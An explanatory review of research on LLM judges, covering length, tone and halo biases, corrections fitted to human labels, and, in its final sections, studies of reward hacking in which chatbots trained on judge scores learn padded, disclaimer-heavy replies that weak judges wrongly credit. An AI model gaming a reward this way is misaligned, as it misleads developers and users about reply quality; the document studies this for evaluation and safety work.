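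Scores for single replies moved slightly in the same direction. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), six judges graded 50 answers and edited versions of them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 and the padded ones 8.78, and most of the other judges also scored the padded answers slightly lower. The grading prompt emphasised correctness and relevance, which may have made the judges less likely to reward length.

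### Almost no length bias, or a 74% win rate

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In June, Norman and colleagues reported a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges in the audit that also measured agreement on MT-Bench. In November, Zarei, Chang and colleagues reported in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner.

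Part of the contrast comes from the units. The June figure is a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation in the November study was about 0.25, which is much less striking than 74% but still more than 20 times the highest value in June.

The choice of judges doesn't explain the rest of the difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B. In June their correlations were 0.010 and 0.002, while in November every judge clearly preferred the longer summary.

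The two studies used very different texts, though. The June audit used MT-Bench, where the answers come from chatbots of widely varying ability and one is often plainly better. For the November study, four strong models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and many of the summaries were almost paraphrases of each other. The November judge also had to pick a winner, whereas the MT-Bench judges could declare a tie. A small influence can decide the result when two summaries differ so little.

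An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a judge always picks the longer text when two are equally good, and otherwise picks the better one, which is the longer one half the time. If 4% of the pairs are equally good, the judge will pick the longer text in 52% of comparisons (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5). If 48% are equally good, the same judge will pick the longer text in 74%.

The winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than the losing ones, which is enough to include another fact from the article. Some of the 74% may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for summaries that cover more.

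Neither figure comes from an edit that changed only length, so neither isolates a cause. On MT-Bench, a preference for length could go unnoticed if the longer answers tended to be slightly worse, because the two effects would cancel out. Norman and colleagues warn that their result covers one prompt and one way of measuring, and shouldn't be taken to mean that length bias is solved. Their figures are consistent with a judge that ignores length when the answers clearly differ in quality. They provide little evidence about answers of similar quality, which are what a developer faces when comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

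Zarei and colleagues then made the summaries nearly equal in length. When given a target word count, one model came within 10% of it in only 7% of first drafts, and another in 60%. So a program counted the words in each draft, sent the model the difference from the target and had it try again, up to 100 times. This method changes the texts, unlike the statistical correction that some leaderboards apply to win rates.

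When the average length difference was reduced to about one word, the longer summary won 57% of the decided comparisons and the correlation fell to about 0.16. The researchers attribute more of the remaining preference to content, but they can't be certain because the repeated revisions may have changed what the summaries said, and no people rated the summaries.

The judges' verdicts were unreliable even when the two summaries were the same length. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the judges reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Developers who correct for length in close comparisons therefore still need to run them in both orders.

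### Tone and politeness

Researchers have tested politeness far less than length. Most experiments on tone concern flattery or strong emotion, which are different from politeness. A support chatbot can be polite without agreeing with the customer, and its developer is more likely to be concerned with apologies than with angry outbursts.

Lukassen and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on emotion. They had an LLM rewrite answers to 150 of their maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, sometimes changing the better answer and sometimes the worse one. The rewrites still changed the 2026 judges' verdicts, and these judges were at least as sensitive to tone as those from 2024. But the order of the answers had almost no effect on their verdicts any more.

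The study's most striking result was for typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time with the original answers, but only 42% of the time when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. Tone could also move the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict, which would matter to a developer using the probability as a training reward.

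These rewrites probably changed more than tone. A fearful solution to an arithmetic problem is likely to be less clear than a calm one, and the two original answers differed in clarity. Some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none. The choice of question and rewrite accounted for 90% of the variation. Either some questions are hard for any judge or some rewrites actually made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human ratings of the same pairs could settle this.

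Gao and colleagues came closer to testing politeness. Their definition of tone bias covers both emotional tone and politeness, as when a judge scores a polite or empathetic answer higher than a blunt one with the same facts. They expected their edits to raise scores, but almost all of the 11 types lowered the average. Because the same edit changed both politeness and emotion, the result can't show how much each contributed.

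The way the researchers selected the edited answers is also hard to reconcile with their results. They kept an edit only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9 out of 10, and sent the rest back for improvement, so edits that GPT-4o scored very low should not have reached the test. Yet GPT-4o later gave the answers with deliberate factual errors an average of 4.00.

*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varies the politeness of the instructions to the judge and keeps the judged texts the same. It can show whether developers should word judging prompts politely, but not whether the judge gives polite chatbot responses higher scores.

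A cleaner test of politeness could start with very small edits. Changing "can you" to "could you" adds no words and hardly alters the request, but raters for the Stanford Politeness Corpus found "could you" more polite. The change should therefore raise the politeness score without affecting the accuracy score.

Apologies need an extra comparison because they also make a reply longer. A developer could write three versions of the refund reply: one plain, one that adds "We're sorry about the delay" and one that adds a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "This message concerns your refund". If the apology raised the helpfulness score and the neutral sentence didn't, length couldn't be the reason. The developer would still have to ask customers whether the apology made the reply more helpful, since by apologizing the shop also accepts that it was at fault.

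## What judges weigh when they choose the better response

Experiments with edited replies usually test one feature at a time. Researchers can also analyze unedited replies statistically to find which qualities correlate with a judge's verdicts. This method covers many qualities at once and shows how a judge trades them off, but it gives weaker evidence of cause because qualities such as length and detail often occur together.

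### Perception and prioritization

Two judges may choose different winners because they see the replies differently, or because they give the same differences different importance. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. It uses "perception" for a judge's view of which reply has more of a quality, and "prioritization" for how much that quality counts towards the verdict.

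Researchers collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets and ran 21 judges on them, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Kimi models but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Each judge chose the better reply in every pair. In separate calls, it also compared the replies on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness, warmth and verbosity, by choosing which reply had more of each. Each quality comparison ran twice, once with the replies in each order, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

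One pair of replies answered a user who asked why the second batch of pancakes browns much faster than the first. The short reply explained that the pan is already hot. The long one covered residual heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan. Of the 21 judges, 18 found the short reply more concise and all 21 found the long one's explanation deeper, but neither judgment determines which reply is better.

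To estimate how much each quality counts, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each judge's verdicts:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d is the result of one comparison: +1 if the judge found more of the quality in reply A, −1 if it found more in reply B, and 0 if it gave no clear answer or changed its answer when the replies swapped order. Each w is the weight of that quality in the judge's verdicts, and b is any general preference for A.

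Suppose two judges agree that A is more concise (+1) and B is more detailed (−1), and b is 0. With these invented weights, they will usually choose different winners:

| | Weight on conciseness | Weight on detail | Sum | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Second judge | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 27% |

The model uses only the direction of each difference. If the first judge thought A was far more concise and the second thought it was slightly more concise, the model would treat this difference in perception as a difference in weights. The judges reported how large each difference was, but Cao and colleagues didn't analyse those answers.

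### How far judges see the same differences

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude the two smallest judges, which picked whichever reply came second about 80% of the time. In one case, the other 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts. All 19 found the second reply more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful.

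A small human study had a similar result. Seven people compared 23 pairs of replies, 21 of which the researchers had chosen because the models disagreed about them. They agreed on the better reply 62.1% of the time and on the individual qualities 92.3% of the time. However, they rated only two or three qualities per pair, and the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect. The study is evidence that people can agree on the qualities of two replies and still disagree about which is better, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

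The 85.9% is less impressive than it looks, because it counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. This test removes many of the close calls, where judges are most likely to disagree. When the judges chose different winners, only 22% of the comparisons passed. The choice of winner wasn't tested this way, since each judge made it in only one order. When the researchers used a single reading for the qualities too, agreement on them fell to 76.5%, almost the same as agreement on the winner (76.7%). The evidence that the judges perceive these qualities alike is therefore strong for clear differences but not for the rest.

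Agreement was also lowest on some of the qualities that matter most. With all 21 judges included, those that chose different winners agreed on 66% of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%. Agreement averaged 76.8% across the quarter of qualities with the largest weights and 87.1% across the quarter with the smallest. When judges disagree about a factual question, the most likely explanation may be that one of them is wrong about the facts.

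The evidence that the judges' priorities differ is stronger. Cao and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of each judge's data and got nearly the same weights, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Between judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61, whereas estimation errors would have lowered it only to about 0.94 if all the judges had shared one set of weights. The differences remained when the researchers used the majority view in place of each judge's own comparisons and fitted the weights again. In that analysis, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

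Different priorities might also explain why judges sometimes chose different winners without disagreeing on any quality. When two judges both gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. But the figure fell to 7.5% when the minimum was 40 qualities, so some of the disagreement probably came from qualities on which at least one judge had given no consistent answer. Some may also have been noise in the overall verdicts.

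Another test suggests that judges' perceptions also matter a great deal. The model reproduced 82.2% of a judge's verdicts when it used that judge's own comparisons and weights. Accuracy fell to 79.9% with another judge's weights and to 73.9% with other comparisons. The researchers warn that the two swaps are not equally large changes, so the result can't show whether perception or weighting matters more. It is still evidence against treating disagreement between judges as mainly a matter of taste.

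### Conciseness, verbosity and politeness

The 87 qualities include parts of helpfulness, such as informativeness, completeness and following instructions, but not helpfulness itself. The appendix has results for conciseness, verbosity and politeness, shown here with correctness for comparison. All these results use the full set of 21 judges.

| Quality | Consistent answers | Agreement when winners differ | Relative weight | Match with dataset labels |
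|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 34.9% | 66.0% | 3.94 | 78.8% |
| Conciseness | 59.9% | 76.6% | 1.29 | 54.7% |
| Politeness | 30.5% | 85.3% | 0.82 | 63.3% |
| Verbosity | 65.4% | 92.5% | 0.80 | 58.7% |

The first column of figures shows how often a typical judge named the same reply in both orders. The agreement column shows how often judges agreed on which reply had more of the quality, so 92.5% for verbosity means that they nearly always agreed on which reply was wordier, not on whether that was good. Relative weight measures the size of a quality's influence but not its direction, and 1 is the average for the 87 qualities. The last column shows how often the dataset's own label marked the reply with more of the quality as better.

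Judges agreed much more about verbosity than about conciseness, even though the two look like opposites. This is probably because a judge can usually tell which reply is wordier from its length, but may also have to decide which words were necessary to judge which is more concise. The weight given to verbosity also varied between judges about 3.6 times as much as estimation error would explain, so switching judges could change how a developer's tests treat long replies.

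The judges often found no consistent difference in politeness, perhaps because most chatbot replies are already polite. Politeness has a slightly below-average weight, but judges may still consider tone, because politeness overlaps with qualities such as warmth (1.41) and empathy (1.62), and this kind of model divides weight among overlapping qualities somewhat arbitrarily. The same applies to conciseness, verbosity and level of detail. A developer can't use these weights to predict how much the win rate would change if the chatbot apologised more often, and a controlled edit would test that better.

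Whether longer replies are better depends heavily on the dataset. In Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, the more verbose reply had the better label 79% of the time, compared with only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. The more concise reply had the better label 34% of the time in Nectar and 78% in PPE Best-of-K. The difference reflects more than taste, because PPE Best-of-K includes questions with correct answers. If its wrong answers tended to be longer, verbose replies would tend to have worse labels even if nobody minded their length.

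### Whether separate criteria give separate scores

Developers score conciseness, helpfulness and politeness separately to learn three different things about a reply. A halo effect would make the separate scores less informative. For instance, a judge might score a reply as more helpful and more concise than it is because its tone is warm. If the effect is strong, all three scores will mostly reflect one overall impression.

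In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Xinyu Hu and colleagues (2024) made edits that each targeted one quality of a text and found that the LLM judges of the time confused different criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Benjamin Feuer and colleagues (2025) studied judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots, and reported correlations above 0.93 between the factors for most criteria. When correlations are that high, separate criteria add little information beyond a single score, which the researchers call factor collapse.

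People can mix up criteria too. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which one person's ratings of coherence and relevance could match each other as closely as different people's ratings of the same quality.

Conciseness may be easier to separate from other qualities than most. Nazar and Treude (2026), in *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation*, had Llama 3 70B rank three summaries of each of 150 files of Java code. One summary came from an LLM and two came from rule-based programs. The judge ranked them on five criteria, and the researchers compared the ranking on each criterion with the combined ranking:

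| Criterion | Rank correlation with the combined ranking |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 |
| Awareness of the code's context | 0.90 |
| Description of the design pattern | 0.88 |
| Conciseness | 0.40 |

The four high correlations could arise without a halo effect. Each criterion is part of the combined ranking, so some correlation is automatic, and four criteria that agree will dominate that ranking. The LLM's summaries may also have been better on all four. They came first for accuracy in 145 of 149 cases, but for conciseness they came first in 67 and last in 72.

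The conciseness ranking didn't just follow length either. One of the rule-based programs, SWUM, wrote the shortest summaries overall, but the judge ranked them first for conciseness only once. The other program, which ranked first 81 times, often wrote sentences such as "No methods call getRadius and getRadius calls no methods." The judge also had a human-written summary for reference, so it may have marked SWUM's summaries down for leaving things out. If so, its idea of conciseness included some completeness. (The published table repeats SWUM's adequacy figures in the conciseness row. The row's totals imply that SWUM came second 120 times and last 28 times.)

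To find a halo effect, researchers have to separate it from real quality, since a well-written text is often good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with twelve judges, who scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five writing skills. Their scores had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 across skills. A statistical model then removed the part of each score that it could attribute to the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness or the difficulty of the skill. The study used the correlation between what remained as its measure of halo, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaged 0.26.

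The human comparison in the original plan used a different set of essays. Trained raters of English essays had halo values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one essay task and 0.26 on another, which suggested that the judges might be worse than people. Sunkavalli then ran the judges on those same English essays and analysed their scores together with the human ones. The direction reversed:

| English essay task | Median judge | Two human raters |
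|---|---|---|
| First task | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second task | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a larger halo than the more affected human rater on either task. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that judges have a larger halo than trained people, but calls the question unresolved. When the analysis included the judges, the human raters' highest halo value rose from 0.26 to 0.59, even though their scores hadn't changed. The measure therefore depends too much on the analysis to settle a close comparison. The study also doesn't cover chatbot replies, where the criteria may overlap more or less than writing skills do.

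Its practical test, which is more useful to developers, had six of the cheaper judges score each skill in a separate call instead of all five at once. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This gives developers a reason to pay for separate calls if they want to know whether a chatbot has become more polite or only better in general. The reason is weaker if they only need the total, because Dev and colleagues found that grading criteria separately made totals less accurate.

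### Corrections fitted to human labels

If a judge's priorities differ from those of the people a chatbot serves, a developer can rewrite the judge's prompt, retrain the judge, or correct its output statistically. Statistical correction needs some replies that people have rated, but it works with commercial models that the developer can't retrain.

Maia Polo and colleagues designed a correction called Bridge. It assumes that every reply has an underlying human score, which nobody observes directly, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

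judge's score = scaling factor × human score + the pull of each feature of the reply

The features include length, bold text, creativity and conciseness (which another LLM scored). Suppose the human score is 1, the scaling factor is 1, and the reply is one standard deviation longer than average. If the pull of length is −0.5, the judge's score will be 0.5. Bridge corrects this by subtracting the pull and dividing by the scaling factor, which recovers the human score of 1. It estimates the scaling factor and the pulls from the replies people have rated.

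Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges from 2024 and 2025, using about 2,800 rated replies from one benchmark and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The clearest result was that all six judges valued length less than people did on both datasets. For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, the pull was −0.54. This means that if one answer was longer than the other by one standard deviation more than average, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it were about 42% lower than the human preference implied. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also valued creative and engaging answers less than people did, and valued bold text more.

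These pulls measure how judges' preferences differ from people's. A judge with a negative pull for length may still prefer long answers, but less strongly than Chatbot Arena's users do. So the result doesn't conflict with the experiments in which some judges rewarded padding, especially since the longer answers on Chatbot Arena often contain more information.

After correcting for testing many features at once, the researchers found no significant difference between any judge and people on conciseness itself. They reported no separate result for politeness. The closest features measured how positive the wording was, and different measures of this gave opposite results on the benchmark.

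One of Bridge's own tests shows why its estimates should be interpreted carefully. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's ordinary scores in place of human ratings, then prompted the same model to mark down replies that contained headers. Bridge's estimate for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, as it should have, but its estimate for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The model may have marked down lists as well, or Bridge may have wrongly attributed some of the header penalty to lists because the two often appear in the same replies.

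Most of Bridge's benefit came from its simplest part, rescaling the judges' scores. With between 20 and 320 human labels, this brought the scores closer to human ratings even without any features. A small company could realistically do this, since its staff could rate 100 replies in a day or two.

Hashemi and colleagues' LLM-Rubric instead predicts how a particular person would rate a conversation. A judge is given nine questions about the conversation, each in a separate call, on qualities such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A small neural network then combines these probabilities to predict that person's rating. The network has some weights shared by all raters and some specific to each rater, because people differ in their priorities and in how generously they use the scale.

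The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations about Microsoft's cloud service and tested it on 223 real ones. Some of the results were:

| Quality | Judge's correlation with people | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Conciseness | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Redundancy | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The judge was GPT-3.5, so the low starting figures are mainly of historical interest. Its predictions of satisfaction had larger errors than if it had given every conversation the average rating. The correlations were still modest after correction, but two other findings may apply more widely. The correction worked much better with all nine questions than with only the one about satisfaction. When the researchers removed the weights for individual raters, the correlation for satisfaction fell from 0.35 to 0.20, so a correction aimed at the average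 person lost a lot of information.

In a further test, the researchers gave the network each person's own answers to the other eight questions, and the correlation for satisfaction rose to 0.72. People's views of the separate qualities therefore predicted their overall view fairly well. The main weakness was that GPT-3.5 couldn't identify those views, and changing the weights can't fully make up for that.

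### Reweighting the 87 qualities

Cao and colleagues used their 87 comparisons for a similar correction. They kept each judge's comparisons but replaced its weights with new ones, fitted separately to the labels in each dataset. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

The average gain depends heavily on a few datasets; the median across all 17 was 2 percentage points. The largest gain, 29.4 points, was on RM-Bench. The researchers had used only the pairs in which the better answer was plain and the worse one was elaborate and heavily formatted, so the new weights could succeed by choosing the plainer answer. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. The next largest gain was 16.5 points on MT-Bench, where agreement rose from 62.1% to 78.5%. But Norman and colleagues found that unmodified judges agreed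 with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs. Although they used different judges and a different selection of pairs, their result suggests that much of this gain may have made up for a poor starting point.

Reweighting can also make a good judge worse. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct, Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted sum of 87 general qualities apparently couldn't replace whatever the model had done to find the right answer. The 87 weights were also fitted on only 463 pairs. The method looks more suitable for matters of style than for questions with a correct answer.

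The researchers also compared reweighting with two alternatives on four judges. The first was fine-tuning, which means training the judge itself on the labels. Reweighting did better with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges with all the labels, which averaged more than 2,000 per dataset. The second was naming the six most important qualities in the judge's prompt. Reweighting the same six did better for three judges and almost exactly as well for the fourth, probably because listing qualities in a prompt doesn't set how much each one counts.

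Six qualities gave most of the benefit of all 87. For Qwen3.5 9B, they raised agreement by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the full set. Using only six also reduces the number of calls needed to compare two replies in both orders from 174 to 12.

Any correction can become outdated when the judge changes. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, average scores for the same Brazilian essays fell by 133 points on Sunkavalli's scale of 0 to 1,000, so continuing to use a correction fitted to the older version would have made every chatbot look much worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. Developers could check for such changes in the same way, using a fixed set of chatbot replies.

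Simple corrections to scores also have limits when the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how strict each judge was on average and adjusted for it, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about individual essays, which adding or subtracting a constant can't fix.

### Whose taste a correction copies

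Correcting a judge brings its preferences closer to those of the people or model that supplied the labels. Cao and colleagues' method would probably reward verbosity if it learned from Nectar and penalise verbosity if it learned from PPE Best-of-K. Nectar's labels come from an AI model, so a judge that matches them better doesn't necessarily match people's preferences better.

Suppose a shop has its support managers label 300 pairs of replies, and they usually choose the shorter one because they want short conversations. The correction learns this preference, and the judge's agreement with the managers rises from 65% to 75%. Customers waiting for a late refund might have preferred the longer reply, which explained the delay and said when the money would arrive. Testing on more pairs wouldn't reveal the problem if the same managers had labelled those too.

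The shop would need labels from its customers, and even those could mislead it, because people who agree to rate replies may have more patience for long ones than people in a hurry. LLM-Rubric can predict each rater's view separately, but it can't determine whose view should count when the shop decides which chatbot to release.

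## What happens when chatbots are trained on a judge's scores

A biased judge can mislead a developer who uses it only for testing, but it doesn't change the chatbot. Once the developer trains the chatbot to raise the judge's score, the chatbot learns to write whatever the judge rewards, whether or not it makes the replies better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score as a sum:

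score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores mostly cancel out over thousands of training examples, because they raise the score of a given kind of reply about as often as they lower it. But the effects of a bias accumulate, because it always shifts the scores in the same direction.

Suppose a judge with a scale from 1 to 5 adds 0.2 points to any reply that ends with "I hope this helps!" If 10% of a chatbot's replies end this way, the bias raises its average score by only 0.02. In training, though, a reply with the phrase tends to score higher than an equally good reply without it, so the phrase becomes more common. If every reply eventually ends with it, the average will have risen by another 0.18 with no improvement in quality. A bias towards length can do more damage, because the chatbot can keep adding paragraphs.

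Both reinforcement learning studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the judge's scores for a group of replies to the same prompt. GRPO makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Since only the differences within a group count, a small bias in the judge can decide which replies the training reinforces when all of them are about equally good.

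The problem predates LLM judges. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that the gap between a learned reward and the quality it is meant to measure grows as training optimizes a model more strongly for that reward.

A judge's bias has no effect on training if the chatbot never triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied judges that check answers to maths problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). To predict which flaw a model would exploit first, they multiplied how often the model already produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. This gave better predictions than the judge's errors alone. A developer can estimate both numbers before training.

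### Weak and strong training judges

The most detailed study of how training on a judge's scores changes chatbot replies is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric, with an average of about 26 criteria in a sample of 500. The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the reply earned.

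The researchers ran the training with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). To check whether a rising reward meant better replies, they had a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts were not used in the reward, so the chatbot could not learn the panel's weaknesses directly.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. This is a cautious estimate of the training judge's mistakes, because a marking didn't count as wrong if even one panel model accepted the criterion.

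| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's replies, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's replies, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

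With the weak judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's medical reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of the run and then slipped to 0.36. By the end, the panel judged that roughly two-thirds of what the chatbot was newly getting credit for was not in the reply. With the strong judge, the judge's reward and the panel's moved together.

Results differed similarly between the two judges on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 0.214 before training. With the weak judge, its score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The paper's text gives the loss with the weak judge as a quarter, but its table of scores doesn't support that figure.

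An ordinary test of the judges would not have led a developer to expect such a large difference. On a separate set of replies marked by medical experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the strong judge scored 80.2. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the strong judge was about as good as they were. The judges were only four points apart on these fixed replies, but by the end of the medical runs the gap in wrongly credited criteria was more than 40 points. The comparison is rough because the replies in the expert test came from other models, but the result fits the idea that training pushes a chatbot towards replies that the judge wrongly rewards.

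Using a bigger chatbot didn't help. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models twice and about five times as large, and the share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Across all four runs, the researchers found 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. For example, a reply that recommends a blood test without explaining why might get full credit under a criterion that requires both. In the second, the judge credited something the reply had implied but never stated. In the third, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three groups were nearly the same for both.

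Stopping training early is a remedy that uses fewer resources, if the developer can tell when to stop. The developer can't rely on the training judge's score for this, because it was at or near its highest at the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the chatbot the rubric, have it write replies, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the chatbot learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the signal reached its best value within 100 training steps of when the panel's reward peaked.

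Stopping at the signal's best point had only a small benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping when the training judge's score was highest lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The signal measures only how closely the chatbot follows the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

### The same judges without the rubric

The medical run with the strong judge looked successful because its reward rose, the panel broadly agreed with the training judge, and the HealthBench score held up. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained chatbot's replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

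The two verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of them the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

For the comparison without the rubric, the panel scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
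| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average reply had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so a large fall in conciseness was to be expected. The lower overall score is more open to question, because no people compared the replies. The prompt for the judges without a rubric also wasn't neutral, since it included an instruction to score a reply that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter one that was fully accurate. Recent judges also tend to mark down padding, as the editing experiments showed. With a different prompt, or with patients as judges, the original model's lead might have been smaller.

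The fall in factual correctness may also reflect the length of the replies. The scale was based on the number of errors, with a 7 for none and a 3 for three or four. A reply that is almost three times as long will usually contain more errors even if each sentence is just as reliable. A separate count of the claims supports this reading. Replies that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the whole reply still comes across more errors.

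These results show that a held-out judge can miss the problem if it uses the training rubric. The panel models took no part in the training, but they still favoured the trained model until the researchers changed the instructions. A developer who wants an independent check therefore needs a different judge with a separately written prompt, and preferably some human readers.

Stronger training judges also reduced this kind of damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even the best of the four trained models, the science model trained with the strong judge, beat its original version in only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

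### Rewards for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. They used an LLM to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something, such as a false statement. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could become bloated or misleading.

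An invented rubric for the late refund shows the incentive. It gives one point for each of nine useful items, such as the date of the payment, and one point for conciseness:

| | Items included | Concise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused reply | 5 | Yes | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Long reply | 8 | No | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Training would push the chatbot towards the long reply. If conciseness were worth five points instead of one, the focused reply would score 0.71 and the long reply 0.57. The right weighting depends on whether the customer needed the three extra items.

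The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of "include something" criteria that the replies met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest rise was for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a chatbot can attach the same warning to almost any medical answer. The share of "avoid something" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. For the same prompt, replies that met more of the "include something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the "avoid something" criteria was unrelated to length. But the comparison used eight checkpoints from one training run, and both length and the number of criteria met rose during the run, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

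A second comparison gives some support to the same conclusion. On HealthBench's prompts, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns things to avoid, the same trained model lost 1.38 points for conciseness and only 0.24 overall. But its checkpoints were trained on the original rubrics. The milder result may come from the different questions, and it is weak evidence of what training on HealthBench's rubrics would have done.

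The direct test would be to retrain the chatbot with more weight on what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this, along with adding penalties for specific faults and updating the rubrics as the chatbot changes, but they tried none of these. Their judging prompt already includes instructions for handling a penalty for being "overly verbose", yet none of the criteria in the training data carried a negative weight. They also trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

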